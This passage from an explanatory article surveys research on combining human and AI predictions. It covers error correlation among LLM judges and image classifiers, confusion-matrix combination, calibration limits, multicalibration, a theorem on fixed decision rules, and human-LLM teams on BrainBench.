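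Researchers now apply the formula to panels of language models that grade other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.391, which makes its nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas fewer than one such item in total would be expected if their mistakes were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.206 for ten judges, so even their unanimous vote counts as only 3.51 independent votes.

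*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites earlier studies that also found high correlations between human experts, from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures can't be used directly in the formula, which needs the correlation between experts' errors, because they measure the correlation between opinions, and opinions also correlate when both experts are right. But the explanations that Broomell and Budescu collect apply to errors too. Experts tend to have similar training and to work from the same data.

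### When one predictor is stronger

Real pairs are seldom equally strong. Let s be the strength (a/σ) of the stronger predictor and t that of the weaker one. The combination that separates right from wrong labels best gives them weights in proportion to

stronger: s − ρt  
weaker: t − ρs

and the combined strength is

r² = (s² + t² − 2ρst) / (1 − ρ²)

When ρ equals t/s, the weight on the weaker predictor is zero and r equals s. The weaker predictor then adds nothing, although it would be useful alone and isn't a copy of the stronger one. The stronger predictor's score already contains all the information the weaker one provides about the label.

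For example, suppose one predictor is 80% accurate on a two-label task and another is 70% accurate. The ratio of their strengths is 0.62. Together they reach 83.9% accuracy if their evidence is uncorrelated, but only 80.7% if the correlation is 0.4. At a correlation of 0.62 they reach 80%, the same as the stronger predictor alone.

Above a correlation of 0.62, the weaker predictor's weight turns negative, so its answer of "bear" counts as evidence against a bear. Accuracy then rises again, to 84.1% at a correlation of 0.9. At such a high correlation, the weaker predictor's score consists mostly of noise that the stronger one shares, so subtracting some of it leaves a cleaner signal, much as noise-cancelling phones use a second microphone to remove background noise.

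Steyvers and colleagues note that a higher correlation can help when the two predictors differ greatly in performance. Relying on this would be risky, because if the true correlation in the example is 0.62 and someone uses the weights suited to 0.9, accuracy falls to about 74%, well below that of the stronger predictor alone.

### What the estimates showed

The fitted correlations support Kerrigan and colleagues' suspicion that two networks are too similar. With the lightest distortion and one pass of extra training, the estimates were around 0.4 between a person and a network, around 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks. The estimates for networks are more certain because a network supplies a probability for every label, while a person gives only one rating. To check whether this difference had produced the pattern, the researchers reduced the networks'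 output to a few confidence levels like the human ones, and the pattern remained.

A mixed pair with less correlated errors may still not be the best choice if one member is very inaccurate. This is why Steyvers and colleagues require the mixed pair to beat both two people and two networks, not just its own better member. Their test suits somebody who already has one judgement and is deciding whether to add a person's or a network's. But it ignores cost, and a second network is usually far cheaper than a second person.

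If all the predictors are equally strong, a mixed pair of one person and one network beats both same-kind pairs whenever its correlation is the lowest of the three. If they are not equally strong, the difference in accuracy must also stay within limits. The researchers compared the three kinds of pair in 320 combinations of distortion, training and networks, and described the band in which the mixed pair won as relatively narrow. Their predicted band uses correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for people and 0.71 for networks. If a person is right on 80% of images with sixteen possible labels, and noise is equal on both sides, then by the formula the network must be right on between about 63% and 96% for the mixed pair to win. Below that range, it would be better to add a second person, and above it, a second network. If the mixed correlation were zero, the lower limit would drop to about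 35%.

AlexNet sometimes fell outside the band, and a person paired with it did not always do as well as two people. Within the band, though, a network that was less accurate than people could be a better addition to a person than a second person, and a person who was less accurate than the networks could be a better addition to a network than a second network. This undermines the common practice of judging whether an AI system is ready for use by whether it has reached human accuracy.

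### What confidence ratings add

The researchers also removed parts of the information to see how much each one mattered. These parts were the network's probabilities, the person's confidence rating, and a component that learned class-specific errors, such as a tendency to mistake dogs for bears. This component plays much the same role as a confusion matrix. The table gives the accuracy of mixed pairs, averaged over the five networks.

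| Information used | Level 80 | Level 95 | Level 110 | Level 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 93.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 74.8% |
| Without class-specific errors | 92.7% | 89.9% | 84.1% | 72.2% |
| Without the person's confidence | 92.8% | 90.2% | 84.4% | 73.8% |
| Without the network's confidence | 91.1% | 88.3% | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| The person's confidence only | 90.3% | 87.6% | 81.5% | 68.6% |
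| None of the three | 89.5% | 85.8% | 76.9% | 63.6% |

In a regression on all the results, the network's confidence had about two and a half times the effect of either of the other two parts, probably because it covers all sixteen labels while the person's rating covers only one.

How much a rating from people helps depends on what else is available. At the highest distortion, the rating added one percentage point when the other two parts were present and five when they were absent. It is also the easiest part to obtain because it takes only one extra click, whereas learning class-specific errors takes many labelled examples.

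### Other evidence that people and image classifiers err differently

The five networks date from 2012 to 2017, and the correlations come from one set of photographs. But several other comparisons suggest that the difference between human and machine errors isn't limited to these networks and photographs.

In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained thirteen classifiers on small photographs labelled by paid workers, who were about 82% accurate. All the classifiers were more accurate than the workers, at 84.5% to 90.0%. One of the simpler classifiers was right on 85.0% of the test images. When it was paired with a single worker, at least one of the two was right on 95.8% of the images. This fell to 92.3% when it was paired with the best of the other classifiers, even though that classifier was eight points more accurate than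 the worker. These figures imply an error correlation of about 0.1 between the classifier and the worker and almost 0.6 between the two classifiers.

Classifiers made similar mistakes even when Liu and colleagues trained them on different workers' labels or gave them different architectures. The researchers also tried a rule that could work in practice. When a classifier's confidence is low, the rule replaces its answer with one from a worker or another classifier. The best classifier gained 2.7 points when paired with a worker and 1.2 when paired with another classifier.

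Carelessness may explain part of this independence. Workers who labelled similar photographs for CIFAR-10H were wrong less than 5% of the time, so many of the mistakes here were probably slips, which would coincide with other errors only by chance. A majority vote of three workers was right 91% of the time, close to what three people with unrelated mistakes would achieve. A radiologist's errors are probably less random.

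Newer networks don't clearly err more like people than older ones did. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, invented six kinds of distortion that are rare even in huge collections of web images, such as replacing a photograph with a mosaic of smaller pictures. They tested 19 people in a laboratory and 58 vision models. The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions, but error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, as it had with older networks. Even the most accurate models were far from reproducing human mistakes, though differences in accuracy, which limit how high error consistency can go, may explain some of the low values.

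Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found more variation between kinds of network. They sorted distorted images by how much the distortion lowered human accuracy, to compare errors at similar levels of difficulty. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, had the most consistently human-like errors, but no model's errors were nearly as consistent with people's as people's were with each other's. Consistency between people also fell sharply when distortion was so severe that everyone was guessing, so a low error correlation on very hard images may only mean that the images contain too little usable evidence.

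Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) come closer to measuring the latent correlation directly in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. They used recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques that had looked at 3,200 images of objects. For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, they found the direction in the neural activity that best separated the two and recorded how far along it each image fell. This distance measures the strength of evidence for each image, so they didn't have to infer it from an answer. They did the same with the internal activity of 43 networks.

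After correction for measurement noise, the correlation was about 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between a monkey and a network. Networks resembled each other about as much as the monkeys did. Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern, with two observers of the same kind about twice as closely correlated as a mixed pair. Qian and colleagues also found that the more accurate a network was on a standard test, the less it correlated with the monkeys. Two monkeys are a small sample, and a correlation between brain recordings may not carry over to spoken or clicked answers. But if the trend holds for people, the predictions of better networks will not automatically become redundant with people's, though the networks may first become too accurate for combining the two to help.

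### Is there a correlation above which no rule helps?

In the equal-strength formula, the gain shrinks as the correlation rises but disappears only at 1. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, make a much stronger claim about rules that use two answers and two confidence levels to make a yes-or-no decision. According to their theorems, such a rule can beat the better predictor only if the error correlation is below a threshold. For two predictors who are both 80% accurate, they put the threshold at 0.8.

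The error correlation is computed from whether each answer is right or wrong, so it has to be converted to a latent correlation before the results can be compared. For two 80% predictors with jointly normal evidence, an error correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.96. The equal-strength formula then gives a combined accuracy of 80.2%, a gain of 0.2 percentage points, whereas the theorem rules out any gain.

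The theorem also covers the rule that achieves it. In the model Guo, Wu and Yiu use, confidence rises steadily with the strength of the evidence, so reporting confidence instead of the evidence loses no information. Following the more confident predictor is then the same as averaging the evidence, which helps at every correlation below 1.

The mistake is visible in the proof sketch. According to the sketch, the chance of picking the right answer in a disagreement falls towards one half as the correlation approaches 1, and a gain becomes impossible once this chance drops below the success rate of always following the more accurate predictor. For two equally accurate predictors, that success rate is exactly one half, which the chance reaches only when the correlation is 1, so the argument gives a threshold of 1. The paper's formula for the threshold doesn't give 0.8 either. It is an approximation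 for predictors barely better than chance, and at 80% accuracy it gives 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

Combining unequal predictors can bring no gain at a certain correlation, as the case of ρ = t/s showed. In the normal model, however, this happens only at that one value, and combining them helps at correlations above and below it.

Guo, Wu and Yiu also tested their threshold on 4,000 pairings of people and networks from ImageNet-16H. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while those above it gained 0.3 (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.8). This is good evidence that strongly correlated pairs gain little, but it cannot show that a gain is impossible, and the equal-strength formula predicts an average gain of about 0.3 for very high correlations. The difference between 0.3 and zero may not matter to somebody deciding whether to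 pay for a second judgement, but it does matter for the conclusion that a better rule isn't worth looking for.

### Predicting a panel's verdict from a few votes

We can also use latent correlations to decide which experts to ask. Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, imagine a hospital that has five radiologists and treats their majority view of an X-ray as the correct answer. Asking all five about every X-ray is too expensive, but a classifier costs almost nothing to run. The hospital would therefore like to predict the majority view using the classifier and as few radiologists as possible.

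The target is thus the experts' consensus, whether or not it is true, which makes correlation between experts useful. If two radiologists always agree, one's answer reveals the other's and so helps predict the vote, even though the second opinion adds no information about the truth.

The model resembles that of Steyvers and colleagues, but each expert has their own parameters. For each image, the classifier and every expert have a list of probabilities, which the model converts to an unbounded scale. A single joint normal distribution describes all the converted lists, including the correlations between experts and between each expert and the classifier. Only the classifier's list can be observed directly, since experts give just a vote, and only when asked.

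For each new image, the method starts with the classifier's probabilities and simulates how the experts might vote. It picks the expert whose vote would most reduce the uncertainty about the majority, collects that vote, and simulates the remaining votes again. It stops when the estimated chance of predicting the wrong majority falls below the user's limit. The method also uses the answers to update the estimated correlations before the next image arrives.

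Kelly and colleagues tried this on two medical datasets, using runs of 250 images. One had chest X-rays that five radiologists labelled normal or abnormal, and the other had images of colon tissue that three pathologists sorted into four categories. The table shows the average number of experts the method had to ask per image to predict every majority correctly. The comparison method, INFEXP, predicts the consensus without modelling correlations between particular experts.

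| Dataset | Size of panel | Correlation model | INFEXP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5 | 2.55 | 3.16 |
| Colon tissue | 3 | 1.58 | 1.82 |

Three matching votes are enough to settle a majority of five, and two are enough to settle a majority of three. The correlation model's averages are both below those numbers, so it often correctly stopped collecting votes while the remaining experts could still have overturned the result. It also needed fewer votes as it learned. On the X-rays, with the limit set at a 1% chance of error, it used an average of 2.56 radiologists' votes per image over the first 50 images and 1.57 over the last 50.

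A version of the confusion-matrix rule adapted to several experts never predicted every majority correctly, even with answers from the whole panel. It multiplies evidence instead of counting votes, so one dissenting expert can outweigh two others. That might sometimes be better if the aim were to find the truth rather than predict the majority.

The method has been tried only on images, and only with small panels and few categories because the number of correlations to estimate grows quickly with both. In two further tests, on everyday photographs, the researchers had to create artificial experts by merging many people's answers. Kelly and colleagues also warn that the method can decide a case without consulting anyone, which could falsely suggest that an expert has reviewed it. And because its accuracy is measured against the panel's answers, a mistake that most of the radiologists share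 counts as correct.

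## What calibration does not guarantee

The confusion-matrix rule needs both calibrated probabilities and conditional independence. Two theoretical results suggest that good calibration does not make independence less important. One concerns the confusion-matrix rule, and the other covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision.

### A model that has already used all the evidence

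Suppose a model extracts everything that can be learned from a photograph, and it puts 70% on bear and 30% on dog. Nobody who sees only this photograph can improve on those numbers. A person looks at the same photograph and answers "bear". This person says "bear" for 80% of bears and for 20% of dogs, so the rule multiplies the odds by four:

7/3 × 0.8/0.2 = 28/3, or 90%

The right probability is still 70%, because the person's answer adds no evidence that the model's prediction didn't already reflect. The double counting comes from the confusion matrix, which averages over easy and hard photographs. This photograph is hard, so the person's answer of "bear" is less reliable than their average record suggests.

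The double counting can also change the decision. If the person answers "dog", the rule lowers the probability of bear to 37% and picks dog, although bear is still 70% likely. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that people draw their answers at random from their private probabilities, so someone who is 70% sure of bear says "bear" 70% of the time. On photographs like this one, the rule would then be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% for the model alone.

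The overall loss of accuracy may be small. Suppose the evidence supports one of the two animals with 90% probability in eleven photographs out of twelve, and with 70% in the twelfth. A person who answers in the way just described then has the 80% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate of the example. The person's answer never overturns the model's on the easier photographs, so accuracy drops only from 88.3% to 87.3%. The probabilities are less accurate. On an easier photograph the correct probability is 90%, but the rule reports 97% when the person and the model agree and 69% when they disagree.

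Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this happens with any model that already gives the best possible probability for each case. The rule leaves such a model's probabilities unchanged only if the person's chance of giving each answer is the same whatever the truth is, which would make the person's answers useless. A combining model fitted to both partners' predictions on past cases can learn to ignore a redundant person, but the confusion-matrix rule cannot.

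### Why the person's calibration gets lost

Calibration depends on how cases are grouped. A model's probability of 70% may be right on average across all the photographs that receive it, but too high for the blurred ones and too low for the sharp ones. People can be calibrated in the same sense, at least in the probabilities they hold privately. Nalisnick and colleagues ask whether the combined probability is still right within the model's groups and within the person's groups.

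The rule is right within the model's groups if the two partners' groupings are conditionally independent. It uses the model's full probability for each case, so every group the model distinguishes keeps its own starting odds. It then multiplies those odds by a factor that depends on the person's answer, and the same factor is correct for all the groups.

The person's one-word answer doesn't show how sure they were. Suppose the model gives a 50% probability of dog for each photograph in a set, and the person answers "dog" for all of them. The person is privately 95% sure for half of the photographs and 65% sure for the other half, and both levels of confidence are accurate. With the same 80% and 20% as before, the rule gives 80% for every photograph, because the confusion matrix averages over the person's confidence. That is correct on average, but it is 15 points too low for the first half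 and 15 points too high for the second.

The proof shows that if the model's output doesn't reveal which of the person's groups a case belongs to, no formula for combining one human answer with the model's probabilities can recover what that answer leaves out. In a simulation with four groups for each partner, the best possible combination had a calibration error of zero within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, the error was 0.09 when the two partners saw related evidence and 0.14 when they saw unrelated evidence. Related evidence helps a little because the model's probability then partly indicates what the person saw.

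### Does the best-calibrated model make the best partner?

To test the theory on human answers, Nalisnick and colleagues returned to ImageNet-16H, using VGG-19 and the images with the lowest level of distortion. They combined versions of the network at different temperatures with one randomly drawn human label per image. They judged the combinations on accuracy, expected calibration error, and log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

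The best-calibrated version of the network did not produce the best combination on accuracy, calibration or log loss. The most accurate combination used a version with a calibration error of 0.22, the best-calibrated combination used one with an error of 0.10, and the combination with the lowest log loss used one with an error of 0.12. On each measure, at least three better-calibrated versions gave worse combinations. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10H.

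This seems to contradict Kerrigan and colleagues, who found that temperature scaling lowered the combined error in eleven of twelve pairs. But they compared only the network's raw output and the fitted temperature, while the later experiment also included temperatures beyond the fitted one. The VGG-19 that Kerrigan and colleagues tested at this level was wrong on about 11% of images. At that error rate, overconfidence cannot produce a calibration error much above 0.11, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. If the later experiment used a similarly accurate version, the network in the most accurate combination, with its calibration error of 0.22, must have been underconfident. Flattening an overconfident network's predictions would then help the pair until the network is calibrated and, on these images, beyond that point.

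Double counting could partly explain this. If two partners share evidence, their combined probability is too extreme unless one of them is made less confident, and the network's temperature is the only parameter available for doing that. This would account for the results on calibration and log loss, but it doesn't clearly account for accuracy, which depends only on the partners' relative weights. Differences in accuracy between neighbouring temperatures can also be small, so which temperature comes out best may depend partly on chance.

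A second experiment varied how much evidence the model and the simulated people shared. It used HAM10000, a collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions, with each patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The model was an image network that received only the photographs. The researchers used other trained classifiers as the "people" so that they could control exactly what information each one received, and they drew single answers from these classifiers' probabilities.

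| What the simulated person saw | Model that gave the best combination |
|---|---|
| The same image, through the same network | The worst-calibrated for accuracy, the fifth-best-calibrated for calibration and log loss |
| The image and the patient data | The third-best-calibrated |
| The patient data only | The best-calibrated, on all three measures |

In the top row, the person's answer is a noisy copy of the model's, so the most accurate policy is to ignore it. An extremely overconfident model causes the combined decision to do this, which is probably why the worst-calibrated version was the most accurate there. In the bottom row, the person and the model have different evidence, conditional independence roughly holds, and calibrating the model is the right choice.

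The pattern held when the researchers made the simulated people less reliable by replacing between 10% and 30% of their answers with random wrong ones, or up to 40% with one fixed diagnosis. The best-calibrated model gave the best combination in all 14 tests with the simulated person who saw only patient data, but in one of 42 tests with the others, including one that used a weaker image network.

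A formula based on age, sex and location is a poor substitute for a dermatologist, who would look at the lesion. Real doctors are closer to the middle row of the table, where some evidence is shared and some is private. When a model is paired with such a doctor, the best temperature for the model alone is unlikely to be the best for the pair. Given enough past cases with both a human answer and a true label, one can instead choose the temperature that works best for the pair.

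A person's private information is very useful for combining predictions, but it causes trouble for delegation, where the choice of who should judge a case is made before the person has seen it. Suppose a model is 75% accurate on a group of lesions that it cannot tell apart. A doctor who knows the patients' histories is right on 95% of one half of the group and 45% of the other half. A delegation system that has only the images cannot separate the halves. Because the doctor averages 70% across the group, the system gives every case to the model and gets 75% right. Sending the doctor the half on which the doctor is 95% accurate would have raised this to 85%.

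Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a delegation system makes the best choices only if it can distinguish cases where the person is more accurate from cases where the model is. The more specialised the person's expertise, the finer those distinctions have to be. A system that could make all of them would contain much of the person's knowledge, and might no longer need the person.

### Calibrating the model within levels of the person's confidence

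Collecting several answers to the same case is one way to recover the confidence that a single answer doesn't show. If each answer is a fresh draw from the person's private probabilities, someone who is 95% sure of "dog" will say it about 19 times in 20, and someone who is 65% sure will say it about 13 times in 20. In practice, people remember their earlier answers, and answers from different people reflect different private probabilities.

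The rule must also use the extra answers only to estimate the person's confidence. If it multiplied each answer into the odds as separate evidence, double counting would get worse. Three answers of "bear" would raise the model's correct 70% to over 99%.

A more direct remedy is to ask people how confident they are and adjust the model to match. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, developed this idea for people who make decisions with a model's help. They assume that a rational person treats higher model confidence as a stronger reason to act. With ordinary calibration, doing so can lead to poor decisions.

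For example, a doctor and a model each judge whether patients would benefit from a treatment. Each row of the table describes a quarter of the patients.

| Doctor's confidence | Model's confidence | Patients who benefit | Model's confidence after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Low | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| High | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| High | 60% | 40% | 40% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because two in five of the patients given 40% benefit, as do three in five of those given 60%. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since 45% of the low group and 55% of the high group benefit. The best policy is to treat the patients in the second and third rows, which makes 75% of the decisions correct. Under this policy, when the doctor's confidence is high, the doctor should treat the patients with the *lower* model score. A doctor who never lets a higher model score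 or higher confidence count against treatment can get at most 70% of the decisions right. This reversal might happen if the doctor and the model are both influenced by the same misleading symptom, so that their agreement is a warning sign.

The remedy is to calibrate the model separately at each level of the doctor's confidence, which statisticians call *multicalibration*. As the last column shows, the doctor can now treat everyone whose score is above 50%, and will get 75% right. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that calibration within levels always makes such a straightforward policy possible, but that ordinary calibration may not, even if the model's probability is the best that its inputs allow, because the person may have information that the model lacks.

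One of their methods for doing this uses past cases that record the person's confidence, the model's confidence and the true outcome. It groups the cases by the person's confidence level, sorts each group by the model's confidence, and cuts it into bins of equal size. The new score for each bin is the share of its cases in which the outcome occurred. The number of cases needed grows with the numbers of confidence levels and bins, and rises steeply as the desired precision increases.

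This procedure also removes the double counting in the bear example. Of the past photographs to which the model gave 70%, 70% would be bears whether the person said "bear" or "dog", so the score would stay at 70%. The new score is already a joint prediction, since it takes the person's confidence as an input. The procedure therefore requires people to state their confidence before they see the model's, and not to adjust the new score again for their own hunch.

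The evidence that this improves real decisions is modest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people on four tasks, such as naming the city in a photograph or dating a painting. People shifted their confidence toward the model's regardless of how confident they were initially, as the theory assumes. The city task had only one reversal of the kind shown in the table and was the only task on which people with the model's help outperformed the model alone. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers call for caution.

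*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment designed to isolate the effect, in which 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red. They then saw a model's probability of red and could change their guess. Three groups of players had the same model, which was perfectly calibrated.

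The groups differed in the cards they saw. In one group, the visible sample leaned towards black when the pile had more red cards than the model's probability suggested, and towards red when it had fewer. Among piles with the same model probability, those whose samples looked redder therefore tended to contain fewer red cards. In the other two groups, the sample was either unbiased or leaned towards the colour the model had underestimated. Players in these two groups whose first guess was not the best one for the pile were at least 15 percentage points more likely than those in the first group to switch to the best guess after seeing the model's probability.

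That comparison is partly confounded, because the biased samples also gave players worse information. A fourth group offers a better test. It saw the same misleading kind of sample, but the researchers had recalibrated the model within levels of players' confidence, using data from 302 other people. The largest reversal fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players chose the best final guess about two percentage points more often. The evidence of improvement was strong for rounds in which the first guess was already the best, where the new scores misled people less, and weak for the other rounds. So removing part of the misalignment brought a small gain, and finer recalibration with more data might bring a larger one.

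Alignment may also make it easier to learn a good policy from experience. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, perfect alignment between human and model confidence makes learning the best policy more efficient.

### Every fixed rule has a bad case

The reversal in the doctor's table depends on how the two partners' judgements relate to each other, which we can't learn from either partner's calibration. Peng and colleagues generalize this observation in a theorem about decision rules. They consider two or more agents, human or machine, whose probabilities are all calibrated, and a rule that turns those probabilities into a yes or no. The rule might average the probabilities, count votes, follow the most confident agent, or do something much more complicated, as long as the same probabilities always produce the same answer.

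A rule is *reliable* if, in every possible population of cases, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent. This requirement is much weaker than complementarity. According to the theorem, only rules that always follow the same agent meet it, with one exception involving agents who are completely certain. Any other rule will, in some population, be less accurate than every agent.

Two populations, each with 15 equally likely inputs, show the problem. For each input, two agents estimate the probability that the correct answer is "yes".

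| Agents' probabilities | Inputs | "Yes" is correct in population A | "Yes" is correct in population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Both agents are calibrated in both populations. Each assigns a 0.9 probability of "yes" to ten inputs, nine of which are "yes", and a 0.4 probability to five inputs, two of which are "yes". An agent that predicts "yes" when its probability is above 0.5 gets 12 of the 15 right.

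In population A, averaging gives the two disagreements a probability of 0.65, so the combined answer is "yes" to both, which is wrong both times, and the score is 11, worse than either agent's. Following the more confident agent fails in the same way, since 0.9 is further from one half than 0.4. The confusion-matrix rule also scores 11 if one agent is treated as the model and the other supplies only a yes or no, because it gives each disagreement a 69% chance of being "yes".

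Someone with labelled examples from population A would learn to answer "no" whenever the agents disagree. This policy scores 13, better than either agent alone. In population B, it scores 11 and averaging scores 13. Each agent produces each probability equally often in both populations and has the same confusion matrix in both, so you can't tell from their individual records which population you are in.

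| Rule | Correct in population A | Correct in population B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow either agent alone | 12 | 12 |
| Average the probabilities | 11 | 13 |
| Answer "no" to disagreements | 13 | 11 |

If a rule accepts the agents' verdict when they agree, there are only four ways it can settle the two possible disagreements. It can say "yes" to both, say "no" to both, always side with the first agent, or always side with the second. Always siding with the same agent is safe because it amounts to using that agent alone. Saying "yes" to both loses in one of the two populations, and so does saying "no" to both.

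### How the proof works

In the proof, Peng and colleagues take any rule that doesn't always follow the same agent and construct a population where it does badly. For example, averaging predictions of 0.9 and 0.4 gives "yes", which overrules the second agent, so they construct a population in which "yes" is wrong.

In a version with 32 inputs, there are three where the first agent gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the second gives it 0.4, and the correct answer is "no". The first agent cannot distinguish these three from 27 others where the answer is "yes". It gives 0.9 to all 30 and is calibrated, because 27 of them are "yes". The second agent cannot distinguish the same three from the remaining two inputs, where the answer is also "yes". It gives 0.4 to all five and is calibrated too, because two of them are "yes". Each agent recognises the "yes" inputs that the other confuses with the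 three, and gives them a probability of 1.

The first agent gets 29 of the 32 right, since it errs only on the three original inputs. The second agent gets those three right but misses its own two, so it scores 30. Averaging misses only the three original inputs and scores 29, the same as the first agent and one fewer than the second.

Averaging also overrules the first agent when the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.9, so there is a mirror-image population in which averaging ties with the second agent and loses to the first. Together, the two populations contain 64 inputs. Each agent gets 59 of them right, and averaging gets 58.

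The same construction works for any number of agents. If a rule doesn't always follow a given agent, it overrules that agent for some set of probabilities. We can use those probabilities to construct a population where the rule does worse than that agent and no better than any other. Mixing one such population for each agent gives a population where the rule does worse than every agent. Probabilities of exactly one half need a separate argument, because an undecided agent has no verdict to overrule.

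### What the theorem leaves open

The construction fails when an agent gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. When a calibrated agent gives a probability of 1, it is always right, so no population can contain an input where following that prediction is a mistake. This permits a limited collaboration in which one agent normally decides and another overrides it only when certain. Peng and colleagues compare this to sports officiating, where an automated system can settle line calls in tennis or offside calls in football while human officials decide the rest.

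High confidence doesn't guarantee that an agent is right when the other agent disagrees. An agent that assigns 0.99 confidence to each of a hundred inputs may be wrong on one of them, and that one may be the input on which the other agent disagrees. Certainty is also hard to verify, since even 300 correct answers in a row are consistent with an error rate of about 1%.

The theorem shows that calibration alone can't guarantee a gain from combining predictions, but it doesn't imply that combining usually fails. The networks and people that Kerrigan and colleagues tested all gained from the confusion-matrix rule, because their errors on those photographs happened to overlap little. The theorem applies only to yes-or-no decisions scored on accuracy, and it is not known whether it extends to problems with more than two labels.

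If probabilities are scored by their squared distance from the truth, averaging never does worse than the worse agent. In population A, where averaging lost accuracy, its mean squared error was 0.132, compared with 0.140 for each agent. Its probability of 0.65 for the two disagreements was wrong, but closer to the truth than the 0.9 that one of the agents gave each time. Accuracy depends only on which side of one half a probability falls, so a small shift can turn a correct answer into an error.

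Methods that come with guarantees need something beyond calibration. Peng and colleagues find two such requirements in the earlier literature, one of which is independence. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) shows that a majority of jurors is more accurate than any single juror if each is right more often than not and they judge independently. Random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, work well partly because randomness makes the trees differ. Nobody can make a person and a model judge independently when both look at the same scan. Errors that overlap less than they would by chance would help even more. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the error correlation for a provable gain, but current models did not naturally meet them in its forecasting tests.

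The second ingredient is a set of past cases that record both agents' judgements alongside the true answer. Such data would distinguish population A from population B. Boosting, which builds an accurate classifier out of many weak ones, uses data of this kind to learn how far to trust each component. Some delegation systems use it to learn when to hand a case to a person. Fitting a logistic regression to the person's answers and the model's probabilities also requires such data, as does calibrating the model separately at each level of the person's confidence.

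Only two of the 15 inputs in population A are disagreements, so a sample of ten labelled cases would contain one or two on average. Collecting a hundred disagreements would take about 750 labelled cases, each with a human judgement. The confusion-matrix rule can work with ten labelled cases because it assumes a relationship between the human and the model that would take a larger sample to measure.

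## Adding people to language models: neuroscience findings and medical diagnoses

Logistic regression can learn from past cases how a person's answers relate to a model's, but its general form has hundreds of weights to estimate. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, preprint 2024, published 2025) uses a much smaller version, with one weight per teammate and a constant, on a task where language models were already more accurate than human experts. Other researchers have tried a different rule on medical diagnoses, where the answer can be any disease. In both cases, combining a person with the models worked better than using the models alone.

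### Picking the real abstract

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, introduced a test called BrainBench. Each item pairs the published abstract of a neuroscience paper with a version altered to report a different result, for example that activity in a brain region decreased when it actually increased. Language models were better than neuroscientists at picking the published abstract.

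Yáñez and colleagues used 100 items that GPT-4 had created from abstracts published in 2023. The human answers came from 171 neuroscience experts, who each judged three items and rated their confidence with a slider. After exclusions, 503 judgements remained, between two and nine per item. The experts were right 69.8% of the time, and the supplement to the preprint breaks this down by confidence:

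| Confidence on a scale of 1 to 100 | Judgements | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 | 174 | 63.2% |
| 34 to 66 | 185 | 66.5% |
| Above 66 | 144 | 81.9% |

The models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat. The researchers measured each model's *perplexity* on both versions rather than asking it for a written answer. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts the text word by word. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and the difference between the two perplexities as its confidence.

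All three models were slightly more accurate than the experts. (The paper plots the accuracies of models and teams but doesn't give the numbers.) Yáñez and colleagues chose to keep the gap small because they expected people to have little to contribute alongside a much better model. They used the GPT-4 items instead of a set written by neuroscientists, on which the models' lead was larger, and they left out the models that scored highest on BrainBench. These choices made a human contribution easier to find.

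### One weight per teammate

The rule turns each teammate's answer into a single number. Its size is the teammate's confidence, and its sign is positive for the first version and negative for the second. Logistic regression then computes

S = β₀ + β_H × x_H + β_M × x_M

P(first version is real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

where x_H and x_M are the numbers for the human and the model, β_H and β_M are their weights, and β₀ is a constant that allows for one position being correct more often than the other.

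Suppose the constant is zero, the human weight is 0.02 and the model weight is 1.5. The model assigns the first version a perplexity 0.6 lower than the second's, which contributes 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The expert chooses the second version with a confidence of 80, which contributes 0.02 × −80 = −1.6. The sum is −0.7, so the first version has a probability of 33% and the team picks the second. If the expert's confidence had been 30, the sum would have been 0.3, and the team would have picked the first version with a probability of 57%. The decision switches at a confidence of 45, where the two contributions cancel.

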